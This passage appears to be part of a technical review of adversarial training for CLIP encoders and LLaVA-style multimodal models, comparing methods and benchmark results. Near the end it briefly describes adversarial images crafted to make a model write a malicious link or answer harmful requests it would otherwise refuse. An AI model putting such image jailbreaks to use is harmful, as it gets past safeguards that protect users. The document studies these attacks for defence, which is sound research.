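Averaging an image's cosine similarities to five descriptions gives its similarity to a single average text vector, apart from a constant factor. So the attack only has to work against one text vector, but that vector describes the class better, which may be why the quality of the descriptions matters. Skipping the filter in step 2 lowered robust accuracy by 1.7 points, and using more than five descriptions didn't necessarily help.

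Zhang and colleagues used SAFT to fine-tune CLIP's ViT-B/32 on Tiny-ImageNet. Across 15 unseen datasets, its accuracy under PGD-100 at 1/255 averaged 35.4%, compared with 31.5% for TGA-ZSR, the best earlier method in their comparison. On clean images, SAFT scored 55.3% and TGA-ZSR 54.6%. SAFT's lead was smaller under AutoAttack, where it scored 30.1% and TGA-ZSR 28.9%.

These AutoAttack figures are hard to interpret because PMG-AFT scored higher on ImageNet under AutoAttack (19.2%) than under PGD-100 (15.0%), although AutoAttack should be the stronger test. The two tests may have used different images or settings.

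SAFT also uses TGA-ZSR's loss, on which the evidence conflicts. Xing and colleagues measured 37.9% accuracy for TGA-ZSR under PGD-10 but 0.07% under AutoAttack. Croce and Hein found similar collapses in models whose gradients were of little use to an attacker. Yet Zhang and colleagues measured 28.9% under AutoAttack at the same budget, and Nguyen and colleagues measured 23.3% on unseen datasets at 4/255, about the same as for TeCoA. The training setups differed, so TGA-ZSR may be robust in some and not in others. Until someone tests the same weights with the same attack code, gains measured only with PGD should be treated with caution.

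On a ViT-L/14, SAFT averaged 53.5% robust accuracy under PGD-100 at 1/255, compared with 43.5% for FARE. SAFT's printed robust and clean accuracies are identical on three datasets, which is almost certainly a copying error. The printed robust accuracies would average 55.7%, so the reported average probably comes from the correct values. On the other 12 datasets, SAFT leads FARE by 11 points.

Training with the descriptions takes more time and memory. One epoch took 1,098 seconds on an A100, compared with 786 for TGA-ZSR, and memory use rose from about 21 to 39 gigabytes. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned on ImageNet for a single epoch, PMG-AFT was the most robust method, but SAFT's clean accuracy was about eight points higher.

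### Merging differently tuned encoders

TeCoA does better on the classes used in training, while FARE preserves more of CLIP's accuracy on other classes. Nguyen and colleagues try to combine these strengths in one encoder with a method called CARE. Averaging the weights of separately trained networks often fails, as it did for Rebuffi and colleagues' classifiers, so CARE keeps its two networks similar throughout training.

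Both start from the same CLIP encoder. One trains with TeCoA's loss and the other with FARE's. A further penalty pulls the TeCoA-type encoder's embeddings of clean images toward those of the FARE-type encoder. Another pulls the FARE-type encoder's class scores on clean images toward those of the TeCoA-type encoder. The attack also begins with five shared steps against both encoders, followed by five separate steps against each. After every update, CARE moves a third set of weights, θ, slightly toward the average of the two:

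$$\theta\leftarrow 0.999\,\theta+0.001\left(\tfrac12\theta_{\text{TeCoA}}+\tfrac12\theta_{\text{FARE}}\right)$$

The user keeps only θ, so the final model is no larger than the original. Training takes about twice the compute of either method alone, because every step involves two networks.

On a ViT-L/14 trained at 4/255, CARE reached 34.5% robust accuracy on the 13 unseen datasets under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 32.4% for FARE and 31.9% for TeCoA. Its clean accuracy on those datasets was 62.2%, about one point above FARE's. CARE also beat both methods on ImageNet, with 78.1% clean and 47.1% robust accuracy.

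FARE sometimes preserves CLIP's abilities better than CARE. When both were trained at 2/255, FARE averaged 67.0% accuracy on clean images from the unseen datasets, while CARE averaged 63.6%. On Cars, FARE scored 70.5% and CARE 54.3%.

Merging accounts for only part of CARE's gain at 4/255. At the end of joint training, the FARE-type encoder alone reached 33.3% on the unseen datasets, and merging the weights added 1.2 points. The figures for ordinary FARE and TeCoA exactly match those of Schlarmann and colleagues, which suggests that Nguyen and colleagues copied them instead of repeating the runs. Small differences in training or testing could therefore explain part of CARE's lead.

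The ViT-B/32 comparison is cleaner because Nguyen and colleagues retrained all the methods themselves at 4/255. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, CARE was the most robust on unseen datasets (25.6%, with PMG-AFT next at 24.0%) but less robust than TeCoA on ImageNet (25.4% against 28.6%). With ImageNet and the unseen datasets weighted equally, CARE, TeCoA, PMG-AFT and TGA-ZSR had average robust accuracies within half a point of one another. CARE's clear advantage was in clean accuracy, where the same average was 55.1%, five points above the next best method.

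## Is it better to train CLIP adversarially from the start?

In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang and colleagues trained ΔCLIP on attacked images throughout pretraining instead of fine-tuning a finished CLIP. ΔCLIP was about twice as accurate under attack as the fine-tuned models, and it lost far less accuracy on clean images. But it also had a larger network, far more adversarial training data and richer captions. The results are good evidence for long adversarial training on captioned web images, but they don't show whether the attacks have to begin at the first step.

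### The recipe

ΔCLIP's image encoder, a ViT-H/14, starts from random weights and trains with the same contrastive min-max loss as AdvXL. Three choices concern the text:

- Wang and colleagues first trained the text encoder on clean data with the same schedule, then froze it. Xing and colleagues later found support for freezing in their fine-tuning runs. When they let AdvFLYP update the text encoder too, average accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255 fell from 37.7% to 33.9%, and clean accuracy fell by two points.
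- Half the captions are the original web texts of DataComp-1B. The other half are synthetic captions for the same images, which describe them in more detail.
- A captioning loss, borrowed from an earlier model called CoCa, also trains the network to write the caption word by word. Wang and colleagues say that it helped clean accuracy and robustness in early experiments, but they don't give the size of the gain.

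The attack grows stronger in three stages:

| Image size (pixels) | Patches | Attack | Training budget | Images seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | 64 | PGD-2 | 4/255 | 5.12 billion |
| 224 | 256 | PGD-3 | 4/255 | 512 million |
| 336 | 576 | PGD-4 | 8/255 | 128 million |

The last size matches the input of LLaVA-1.5, the multimodal language model that Wang and colleagues later built on ΔCLIP. All the attacks change only images, so the text encoder has no protection against altered text. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) addresses this by adversarially fine-tuning CLIP's text encoder.

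### Zero-shot results

Wang and colleagues tested zero-shot classification on 15 datasets. They measured clean accuracy on all the images and robust accuracy on 1,000 random images per dataset, using two APGD attacks of 100 iterations each at ℓ∞ 4/255. The table gives percentages for nine of the datasets and the average over all 15. OpenCLIP is an open reproduction of CLIP, trained on LAION-400M without attacks. OpenAI's model uses 336-pixel images, like ΔCLIP. Ordinary CLIP scored 0% under attack on every dataset.

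| Dataset | OpenAI CLIP, clean | OpenCLIP, clean | FARE⁴, clean | ΔCLIP, clean | TeCoA⁴, attacked | FARE⁴, attacked | ΔCLIP, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6 | 72.8 | 70.8 | 74.8 | 42.5 | 35.4 | 60.0 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.5 | 46.5 | 23.7 | 46.1 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 21.6 |
| ObjectNet | 71.7 | 59.9 | 43.9 | 63.3 | 13.1 | 9.7 | 42.9 |
| ImageNet sketches | 61.0 | 59.6 | 56.7 | 68.3 | 34.3 | 30.9 | 57.4 |
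| CIFAR-10 | 94.9 | 94.7 | 76.3 | 95.1 | 29.7 | 27.2 | 68.0 |
| Cars | 79.4 | 89.6 | 63.8 | 91.7 | 8.5 | 12.7 | 88.0 |
| Aircraft | 33.3 | 25.0 | 22.0 | 40.3 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 30.4 |
| Flowers | 78.2 | 75.6 | 58.0 | 77.0 | 12.4 | 12.2 | 66.8 |
| EuroSAT | 61.4 | 62.3 | 18.2 | 37.8 | 6.5 | 11.1 | 5.0 |
| Average of 15 | 73.4 | 70.0 | 56.4 | 71.2 | 25.0 | 23.8 | 54.6 |

ΔCLIP had the highest robust accuracy on every dataset except EuroSAT. It also kept a larger share of its clean accuracy under attack, about 77% on average compared with 42% for FARE⁴. The sampling error from using 1,000 images is too small to matter for gaps of this size. Schlarmann and colleagues' ImageNet results for FARE⁴ and TeCoA⁴ come from a different sample and are within about two points of these.

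Weak baselines don't explain the gap either. Wang and colleagues' clean accuracies for TeCoA⁴ and FARE⁴ on Cars and EuroSAT match Schlarmann and colleagues' to within 0.1 points, so both groups evidently tested the same weights. Those TeCoA weights come from Schlarmann and colleagues' revised recipe, which *Quality Text, Robust Vision* found consistently better than the original. Newer fine-tuning methods have since gained a few points. CARE, the merged encoder of Nguyen and colleagues, beat TeCoA⁴ by 2.8 points on ImageNet, while ΔCLIP beat it by 17.5.

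The most striking result is on Cars, where ΔCLIP reached 88.0% under attack and FARE⁴ reached 12.7%. The training data explains a little of this 75-point gap, because OpenCLIP classified clean Cars images about as well as ΔCLIP and ten points better than OpenAI's model. ΔCLIP's accuracy also fell only 3.7 points from clean to attacked images, which is unusually small for a 4/255 attack on a task with 196 similar classes. One of the two APGD attacks uses a loss that stays effective against overconfident networks, but the test left out the rest of AutoAttack, including the gradient-free Square Attack. A full AutoAttack run would show whether the result holds.

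On EuroSAT's satellite images, ΔCLIP's 5.0% accuracy is worse than guessing among the ten classes. FARE⁴'s 11.1% is about what a model would score by giving every image the same label, so neither model is usable under attack. OpenCLIP reached 62.3% on clean images, so models can learn this task from ordinary training on web data, but adversarial training on web data seems to lose that ability. Xing and colleagues' basic AdvFLYP, which also used web images, scored 4.7% under AutoAttack at 1/255, while TeCoA scored 13.1%. Land types may differ mainly in faint colour and texture, which a small change to every pixel can erase, but nobody seems to have tested this.

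### What adversarial training cost on clean images

Wang and colleagues describe their models as the first robust ones to match ordinary models on clean data. On average, ΔCLIP comes within 2.2 points of OpenAI's CLIP, but the comparison favors ΔCLIP because OpenAI's model is a ViT-L, about half the size of ΔCLIP's ViT-H. The right comparison is with an ordinary ViT-H/14 trained on the same images and captions. Wang and colleagues may have had such a model, since training a text encoder on image-caption pairs normally produces an image encoder too, but their tables don't include one.

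Adversarial training probably explains little of the drop on ImageNet-A from 77.5% to 46.1%. OpenCLIP scored 46.5% without any adversarial training, and Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI's private dataset tends to favour ImageNet-A. However, FARE⁴ started from OpenAI's weights and fell to 23.7%, so its fine-tuning did reduce accuracy.

ΔCLIP also does well at finding images by caption, scoring 49.2 on COCO image retrieval, compared with 37.1 for OpenAI's model and 34.2 for FARE⁴. The synthetic captions and the captioning loss probably explain much of this gain, and neither requires adversarial training.

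### How much of the gap comes from adversarial pretraining?

ΔCLIP differs from the fine-tuned models in almost every respect:

| | ΔCLIP | TeCoA⁴ and FARE⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| Image encoder | ViT-H/14 at 336 pixels | ViT-L/14 at 224 pixels |
| Starting weights | Random | OpenAI's CLIP |
| Attacked images seen in training | 5.76 billion, from the web | 2.6 million, from ImageNet |
| Text | Web and synthetic captions | Class names (TeCoA) or none (FARE) |
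| Attack steps in training | 2 to 4 | 10 |
| Largest training budget | 8/255 | 4/255 |

Network size and resolution seem to matter least. Malik and colleagues tested several encoders in LLaVA on COCO captioning, using APGD-Ensemble at 8/255. Two adversarially pretrained encoders scored 53.1 (ViT-L) and 57.2 (ViT-H), while FARE⁴, a ViT-L that they retrained at 336 pixels, scored 17.9. The larger network therefore explains about four points of a 39-point lead. This comparison is weakened by the attack being twice as strong as FARE⁴'s training budget, though the pretrained ViT-L also led by 35 points at 4/255 under a single APGD run. Malik and colleagues also call FARE a "plug-and-play" defence, meant for an existing language model, so it may have been at a disadvantage against encoders that had LLaVA trained around them.

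Training data matters more. When Xing and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on web pairs (AdvFLYP) instead of on ImageNet with TeCoA, accuracy on Cars under AutoAttack at 1/255 rose from 11.8% to 22.5%, while the average over 14 datasets rose by less than three points. The contrastive loss alone doesn't explain the gain, because using it on ImageNet with class names as captions gave an average a point below TeCoA's.

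Increasing the web data from 100,000 to one million pairs also raised the full AdvFLYP's average robust accuracy from 31.8% to 37.7% and its clean accuracy from 53.7% to 55.8%. ΔCLIP processed thousands of times as many images in training as these runs did, so scale could account for much of its advantage.

The evidence is weakest for captions. The natural fine-tuned model to compare with ΔCLIP is the ViT-L/14 from *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, which was trained at 4/255 on model-written captions of ImageNet images. Its weights are on the *QT-AFT* page of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Wang and colleagues couldn't include it because it came out six months after ΔCLIP. They also didn't train ΔCLIP without the synthetic captions.

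Training at 8/255 in the last stage probably helped too. FARE's ImageNet accuracy at 4/255 doubled when its training budget rose from 2/255 to 4/255. Raising the training budget above the test budget should improve robustness less and slightly reduce clean accuracy. The last stage accounted for only 2% of ΔCLIP's training images.

Malik and colleagues' results also bear on Wang and colleagues' explanation that fine-tuning on ImageNet overfits because the images lack variety. AdvXL's ViT-H, whose training ended with adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet, averaged 32.9 on captioning when used in LLaVA and attacked with APGD-Ensemble. The smaller pretrained ViT-L, which had no ImageNet stage, averaged 41.6. Without an attack, they scored 21.0% and 39.0% respectively on questions about text in photographs. The ImageNet stage seems to have removed abilities that aren't needed to distinguish ImageNet's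 1,000 classes.

### Do the attacks have to begin at the first step?

No published run seems to have started from an ordinary CLIP and trained it adversarially on billions of captioned images, with the same network, captions and budgets as ΔCLIP. Smaller runs suggest that this could work. Ordinary pretraining before adversarial training worked well for Singh and colleagues' ImageNet classifiers and for DeACL. ΔCLIP's own text encoder also learned from clean data first.

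If adversarial training starting from a normally trained CLIP worked as well at this scale, it would save compute for anyone who already has a good CLIP. Fine-tuning and pretraining would then differ mainly in how many captioned images they attack, and the useful question would be how many to use. AdvFLYP attacks one million, which is near the low end.

### Smaller versions and replications

Wang and colleagues have released two sizes of ΔCLIP under a licence that allows commercial use with attribution. The larger one is on Hugging Face's *delta clip h14 336* page. Comparing FARE⁴ with the smaller one, a ViT-L/14 for 224-pixel images, would remove the confounds of model size and image resolution. But the smaller model's card, on the *delta clip l14 224* page, gives no accuracy figures and still describes the larger model.

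The two pretrained encoders that Malik and colleagues used may be these same weights. Their paper describes the encoders as variants of AdvXL that skipped the ImageNet stage, and the network sizes match. If so, a second group has confirmed the robustness inside LLaVA, but not the zero-shot figures. No other group seems to have repeated the pretraining, which took about 600 times as much compute as fine-tuning a ViT-L.

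### Choosing a route

Someone who only needs a robust CLIP can download either kind, so the compute used in training matters less than the work of switching. FARE stays close to CLIP's embeddings, so an image search engine with a billion stored embeddings can switch to it without recomputing them, and a language model built on CLIP can use the new encoder without retraining, with some loss of accuracy. ΔCLIP has its own embedding space and text encoder. Wang and colleagues call it a drop-in replacement "in many cases", which is fair for zero-shot classification, but the search engine would have to embed every image again.

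Malik and colleagues argue that staying close to CLIP's embeddings limits robustness. The zero-shot results only partly support this. TeCoA⁴ doesn't constrain its image embeddings this way, but it was hardly more robust than FARE⁴ on average (25.0% against 23.8%). However, TeCoA⁴ is still trained to match images to CLIP's text embeddings, so it isn't entirely independent of CLIP's embedding space.

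A linear map may make switching easier. To find out which robust encoders would suit a language model, Malik and colleagues trained a matrix W that translates a robust encoder's features φ_r into CLIP's image embeddings φ_c, by minimizing

$$1-\cos\big(\phi_c(x),\,W\phi_r(x)\big)$$

over many clean images. The translated features then work with CLIP's ordinary text embeddings. Under PGD-10 at 1/255, AdvXL's large encoders kept strong zero-shot accuracy after translation, while networks trained adversarially only on ImageNet did much worse. Malik and colleagues used the map only as a diagnostic, and 1/255 is a small budget, so how well it would serve as a bridge between ΔCLIP and systems built on CLIP is still unknown.

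Fine-tuning is still the practical choice for a specialized CLIP, such as one trained on medical scans, because no adversarially pretrained version is available to download and few owners could afford to train one.

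## Does a robust image encoder protect a multimodal language model?

A robust image encoder protects a multimodal language model from much of the damage that small changes to an image can do. Choosing a robust encoder matters far more than adversarially training the language model, which helps only if the encoder is already robust. Adversarially pretrained encoders again do better than adversarially fine-tuned ones, partly because a model built around them loses less performance on ordinary images.

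### From pixels to words

LLaVA-1.5, the version that most of these studies use, joins three networks. CLIP's ViT-L/14 cuts a 336-pixel image into 576 patches and computes a list of features for each. A small network called the projector turns each list into a vector of the kind the language model uses for words. The language model, Vicuna-7B, takes in these vectors along with the user's question and writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training minimizes

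$$L(x,p,y)=-\sum_{t}\log P\big(y_t\mid y_{<t},\,x,\,p\big),$$

where x is the image, p the question and y_t the t-th token of the correct answer.

An attacker with access to the weights backpropagates this loss through the language model, the projector and the encoder to the pixels, then takes PGD or APGD steps that raise it. If the attack cuts the probability of the token "dog" from 0.9 to 0.01, that token's loss rises from 0.1 to 4.6. A wrong token also affects the rest of the answer, because the language model generates each token based on the previous ones.

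The weakness seems to lie mainly in the encoder. Malik and colleagues crafted adversarial images against one LLaVA and tested them on others that had different encoders but the same original language model. At ℓ∞ 8/255, images crafted against a LLaVA with AdvXL's ViT-H encoder cut its captioning score from 108.4 to 44.1. The LLaVA with ordinary CLIP still scored 111.8 on the same images, down from 126.5 on clean ones. If the attack had exploited the shared language model, it should have lowered the second LLaVA's score more.

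### How CIDEr scores a caption

CIDEr, the usual captioning score, compares a model's caption with several written by people. It breaks each caption into runs of one to four words and gives more weight to runs that are rare in the dataset, so "skateboard" counts for much more than "a man". It computes the cosine similarity between the weighted counts of the model's caption and those of each human caption, then averages over the human captions and the run lengths. Scores aren't percentages and can exceed 100. LLaVA with ordinary CLIP scores about 120 on COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs.

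CIDEr measures overlap in wording, so a caption that gets the main object wrong can still earn some points. A score of 18 therefore means most captions have little to do with the picture. For questions about images, the studies report accuracy against human answers.

### Swapping the encoder in a finished model

The simplest defence is to replace the image encoder in a trained LLaVA with a robust one and leave the rest of the model unchanged. The new encoder must then produce nearly the same features as CLIP's, as FARE and Sim-CLIP are meant to do.

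Liu, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *AdPO*, train the encoder on generated text instead of on embeddings alone. They put CLIP's encoder into a tiny LLaVA whose language model has 450 million parameters, and update only the encoder:

1. PGD-10 attacks the image at ℓ∞ 2/255 with FARE's loss.
2. The small model describes both versions. The description of the clean image, y_w, becomes the preferred answer, and that of the attacked image, y_l, the rejected one.
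3. Training raises the probability of y_w for the clean image and lowers that of y_l for the attacked image.

Step 3 uses a loss from preference optimization, a method for training language models on pairs of better and worse answers:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x+\delta)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x+\delta)}\right)$$

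Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the original model, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. This loss can fall without the model describing an attacked image correctly, because the model can reject one wrong description and still give another. AdPO therefore adds a second loss that trains the model to give y_w for the attacked image too. This loss weights each token by the probability the model already gives it, which limits overfitting. The method needs no human labels, but any mistake in the model's description of a clean image becomes part of the training target.

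The trained encoder then goes into the full LLaVA-1.5 model. In Liu and colleagues' tests, AdPO scored 115.3 on clean COCO images, close to ordinary CLIP's 115.5, and 47.6 under an attack at 4/255. FARE, trained at the same budget, scored 109.9 and 31.0. Malik and colleagues also found AdPO better than FARE, but under APGD-Ensemble, their stronger attack, both were far behind adversarially pretrained encoders.

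Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, add captions to FARE. Their method, DAFT, trains the encoder φ on attacked images z with the loss

$$\max\big(\cos(\phi(z),t^-)-\cos(\phi(z),t^+)+0.2,\;0\big)+0.5\,\|\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\|_2^2.$$

In the first term, t⁺ is the embedding of the image's own caption, and t⁻ is the embedding of the most similar wrong caption in the batch. The term is zero only when the correct caption's similarity to the image exceeds the wrong caption's by at least 0.2. If the similarities are 0.30 and 0.25, for example, the term is 0.15. The second term comes from FARE.

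DAFT's gains over FARE are small. At 4/255, the average captioning score over COCO and Flickr30k (another set of captioned photographs) was 32.7 for DAFT and 30.6 for FARE. On clean images, FARE scored higher, at 82.7 to DAFT's 80.8. Both methods trained on COCO images, but only DAFT used the captions, and its lead at 4/255 was larger on COCO (2.9 points) than on Flickr30k (1.2). The caption term was less effective alone than FARE's term, which keeps the encoder close to CLIP. At 2/255, the caption term alone scored 30.1, FARE's term alone 39.2, and the two together 41.5.

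### Training the model around the encoder

The alternative is to choose a robust encoder and then train LLaVA on top of it, so the encoder doesn't have to imitate CLIP. LLaVA's normal training has two stages, both with the encoder frozen. Stage 1 trains the projector on a large set of images paired with text. Stage 2, called instruction tuning, trains the projector and the language model on example questions and answers about images.

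Malik and colleagues compared encoders under this recipe, with no attacks used during LLaVA's training. The table gives results for COCO captioning and the average over four sets of questions, both on clean images and under APGD-Ensemble at 8/255. FARE⁴ and Sim-CLIP⁴ are the versions retrained for 336-pixel images.

| Encoder | COCO, clean | COCO, attacked | Questions, clean (%) | Questions, attacked (%) |
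|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP, ViT-L | 121.3 | 1.6 | 54.6 | 0 |
| FARE⁴, ViT-L | 108.7 | 17.9 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| Sim-CLIP⁴, ViT-L | 106.8 | 15.0 | 46.4 | 13.1 |
| Adversarial training on ImageNet only, ViT-B | 77.3 | 11.3 | 36.6 | 10.1 |
| AdvXL, ViT-H | 106.3 | 43.9 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| AdvXL, ViT-g | 108.4 | 45.3 | 45.8 | 22.4 |
| AdvXL without the ImageNet stage, ViT-L | 120.3 | 53.1 | 51.9 | 25.9 |

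The adversarially pretrained ViT-L is the most robust of these encoders and costs almost nothing on clean COCO images.

FARE is meant for an existing language model, but separate runs suggest that this doesn't explain the gap. Malik and colleagues fully fine-tuned the language model around each encoder, instead of training only a small LoRA addition as in the table. FARE⁴'s clean COCO score rose to 117.9. Under a single APGD run at 8/255, it scored 46.7, slightly below the 48.6 it had reached with LoRA, while AdvXL's ViT-g scored 75.6. Full fine-tuning can help the language model use FARE's features better on clean images, but it doesn't make the features more stable.

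Some multimodal models use several image encoders at once, and the least robust one determines how robust the model is. When Malik and colleagues added ordinary CLIP to a LLaVA with AdvXL's ViT-g, the model's average score over three tasks rose from 66.6 to 85.5 on clean images but fell from 53.6 to 12.7 on adversarial images at 4/255.

### Predicting which encoders will work

Training a LLaVA for every candidate encoder takes a lot of compute, so Malik and colleagues devised a preliminary test that uses the linear map described above to translate a robust encoder's features into CLIP's embedding space. If such a simple map can recover CLIP's embedding, the robust features contain the kind of information that CLIP associates with language, in a form that a projector can probably use. If zero-shot accuracy with the translated features also remains high under attack, that information is stable.

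The later LLaVA results agreed with the linear-map test. AdvXL's ViT-H and ViT-g did well on both, and the ImageNet-only ViT-B did badly on both. But only these three encoders had results from both, and the ViT-B is much smaller than the other two. The ImageNet-only ConvNeXt-L, with 198 million parameters, would have been a fairer check on whether size or training data explains the difference, but Malik and colleagues tested it only with the linear map.

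The ViT-B's results in LLaVA suggest that much of its failure comes from missing image detail rather than from attacks. It scored 77.3 on clean COCO images, 44 points below ordinary CLIP, and answered only 9.8% of questions about text in photographs correctly, compared with 42.9% for CLIP. As with AdvXL's ImageNet stage, training on ImageNet classes doesn't require the encoder to preserve details such as the words on a sign, and the language model can't describe details missing from the encoder's output.

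### Adversarial training of the language model

Instruction tuning can also use attacked images, with LLaVA's loss on the correct answer in place of a classification loss.

Two groups have tried this with ordinary CLIP, and it failed for both. Wang and colleagues, who built ΔCLIP, describe the result as "a completely crashed model". Malik and colleagues used PGD-3 at 4/255 and kept the encoder frozen. On clean images, the average captioning score fell from 100.3 to 54.8 and question-answering accuracy fell from 54.6% to 36.6%. Under APGD-Ensemble at 8/255, both scores were zero.

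The language model probably learns to ignore the image and guess common answers from the question alone. Classifiers did much the same when they were fine-tuned from ordinary weights at full attack strength from the start. Raising ε gradually solved the problem for classifiers, but neither group tested it. It would probably help less with a frozen encoder, because the language model can't repair unstable features.

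Adversarial instruction tuning works when the image encoder is robust. Wang and colleagues trained a LLaVA normally around the robust encoder ΔCLIP and called it ΔLLaVA. They also trained two versions with adversarial instruction tuning, called Δ²LLaVA. Δ²LLaVA⁴ used PGD-3 at 4/255, and Δ²LLaVA⁸ used PGD-5 at 8/255.

| Model | COCO, clean | COCO, 4/255 | COCO, 8/255 | VQAv2, clean (%) | VQAv2, 4/255 (%) | VQAv2, 8/255 (%) |
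|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with ordinary CLIP | 121.7 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 71.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| LLaVA with FARE⁴ | 106.8 | 52.8 | 30.4 | 66.4 | 30.5 | 20.7 |
| ΔLLaVA | 120.1 | 100.1 | 76.4 | 74.8 | 59.6 | 41.1 |
| Δ²LLaVA⁴ | 116.6 | 104.4 | 79.8 | 73.8 | 64.9 | 43.9 |
| Δ²LLaVA⁸ | 108.6 | 95.4 | 81.3 | 69.5 | 61.0 | 52.4 |

Most of the gain over FARE⁴ comes from the encoder. On COCO at 8/255, ΔLLaVA scores 46 points higher than FARE⁴, and adversarial instruction tuning adds at most another five. The tuning helps question answering more, where Δ²LLaVA⁸ gains 11.3 points. However, Δ²LLaVA⁸ scores 11.5 points below ΔLLaVA on clean COCO images, and its captions are worse even at 4/255. Δ²LLaVA⁴ improves both tasks under both attacks and loses only a little on clean images, so it is the better choice unless the attacker is likely to use the larger 8/255 budget.

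Malik and colleagues found a similar pattern with their pretrained ViT-L. Adversarial instruction tuning raised the average captioning score under APGD-Ensemble at 8/255 from 41.6 to 43.5 and question-answering accuracy from 25.9% to 30.2%. The captioning score on clean images fell from 96.1 to 92.1. Three attack steps worked slightly better than one or five. Also using attacks in Stage 1 didn't help captioning and raised question-answering accuracy by only half a point.

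### Should the encoder keep learning?

The two groups disagree about whether to update the encoder's weights during adversarial instruction tuning. LLaVA's normal recipe freezes them. Wang and colleagues updated them in Δ²LLaVA, at one twentieth of the base learning rate. Malik and colleagues found that updating the encoder lowered the captioning score under APGD-Ensemble at 8/255 from 43.5 to 35.1, below the 41.6 they got without adversarial instruction tuning.

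Wang and colleagues didn't report a run with the encoder frozen, so their results show only that tuning everything together, with the encoder changing slowly, works better than no adversarial tuning. Freezing the encoder might have worked even better. But Δ²LLaVA was slightly more robust than ΔLLaVA at captioning, which suggests that updating the encoder doesn't always do as much damage as it did in Malik and colleagues' runs.

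The learning rate is the most likely explanation, since updating the encoder at one twentieth of the full rate would keep it close to its robust starting point. The groups also used different encoder sizes and test images. Freezing the encoder is the safer default until someone trains the same model with it frozen, updated slowly and updated at the full rate. Freezing also preserves an encoder that other systems may share.

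### What happens on ordinary images

A robust LLaVA has to stay useful when it isn't under attack. Wang and colleagues tested this on several benchmarks, including MME, which has questions on recognizing objects, scenes and text, and POPE, which measures hallucination (describing things that aren't there) by asking whether a named object is in the picture. The POPE score combines the share of the model's "yes" answers that are correct with the share of the objects present that it finds. Higher is better in every column.

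| Model | VQAv2 (%) | Text in photographs (%) | MME | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with ordinary CLIP | 76.6 | 46.1 | 1511.3 | 85.9 |
| LLaVA with TeCoA⁴ | 62.9 | 20.4 | 1186.5 | 75.0 |
| LLaVA with FARE⁴ | 67.8 | 27.1 | 1292.8 | 77.8 |
| ΔLLaVA | 75.9 | 45.1 | 1441.5 | 84.8 |
| Δ²LLaVA⁴ | 74.1 | 44.5 | 1399.0 | 84.2 |
| Δ²LLaVA⁸ | 69.4 | 38.9 | 1325.5 | 83.0 |

The fine-tuned encoders lose the most accuracy on questions about text in photographs, which depend on fine detail. Lower resolution may explain part of this loss, since Wang and colleagues used FARE⁴ and TeCoA⁴ encoders fine-tuned on 224-pixel images. It doesn't explain all of it, because the FARE⁴ that Malik and colleagues retrained at 336 pixels still answered only 31.0% of these questions correctly, compared with 42.9% for ordinary CLIP. ΔLLaVA stays close to the ordinary model throughout, helped by an image encoder about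 twice the size.

Malik and colleagues' POPE scores follow the same order, with 86.4 for ordinary CLIP, 83.4 for their pretrained ViT-L and 77.1 for FARE⁴. Adversarial instruction tuning raised their model's score to 84.8 but slightly lowered that of Wang and colleagues' model, so the tuning evidently has no large effect on hallucination. When an encoder loses detail, the language model probably fills in objects that usually appear in such scenes.

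This also affects how to interpret attacks that try to make the model write a particular sentence, such as a link to a malicious website. At 4/255, Wang and colleagues' attack always succeeded against ordinary CLIP and never against the robust encoders. But the robust models' captions for the attacked images scored 65.2 with TeCoA⁴, 80.4 with FARE⁴ and 121.1 with ΔCLIP. A model that often writes something irrelevant also avoids the attacker's sentence, so the success rate alone makes weak encoders look better than they are.

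### Harmful answers

An altered image can also make a model answer a harmful request that it would otherwise refuse. Malik and colleagues paired harmful prompts with images optimized to make toxic answers as likely as possible. Their robust models produced substantially less toxic text at every attack strength, even though their training didn't involve harmful requests. A robust encoder makes it harder to manipulate the language model through images, but it can't protect against a harmful request whose wording alone gets past the model's refusals, because text doesn't pass through the image encoder.

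### Adding noise instead of retraining

Malik and colleagues also tried a defence that needs no training, adding random noise to each image before an ordinary LLaVA processed it. This barely changed the results on clean images and raised the scores under attack from near zero to about the level of robust models.

The features help explain why. With ordinary CLIP, the cosine similarity between the features of an attacked image and those of its clean version was 0.53, and adding noise raised it to 0.71. An attack on a fragile encoder depends on a precise pattern of pixel changes, and noise disrupts that pattern more than it disrupts the visible content. With the adversarially tuned model, the attack changed the features little, and the similarity was about 0.95 with or without noise.

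Changing the prompt, for example by warning the model that the image may have been altered, gave an ordinary LLaVA only marginal gains under the APGD-Ensemble attack.

How well noise works as a defence depends on what the attacker knows. In the main test, the attacker had the model's weights but not the noise added to each image. Malik and colleagues also tried a stronger attack that averages the loss over many noisy copies of the image, so that the perturbation works whatever the noise is. The defence still helped, but they acknowledge that the gains don't extend to a fully informed attacker who adapts the whole attack to the defence. Noise may be useful for someone who can't retrain a deployed model, but it doesn't replace a robust encoder.

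## Against which attacks does the robustness hold?

A robust accuracy figure applies only to the attack, budget and norm used in the test. Models trained adversarially on billions of web images lose less accuracy than fine-tuned ones when the attack gets stronger, and they also resist ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks that they weren't trained on. But at 16/255, a targeted attack ruined the captions of every LLaVA tested in the ΔCLIP paper. The AdvXL and ΔCLIP papers don't test patches or text written into an image.

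### A stronger attack within the same budget

Malik and colleagues attacked the same LLaVA models at ℓ∞ 8/255 with a single APGD run and with the stronger APGD-Ensemble. The table gives CIDEr captioning scores on COCO and accuracy on VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs.

| Encoder | COCO, single APGD | COCO, APGD-Ensemble | VQAv2, single APGD | VQAv2, APGD-Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
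| Ordinary CLIP, ViT-L | 6.3 | 1.6 | 26.3 | 0 |
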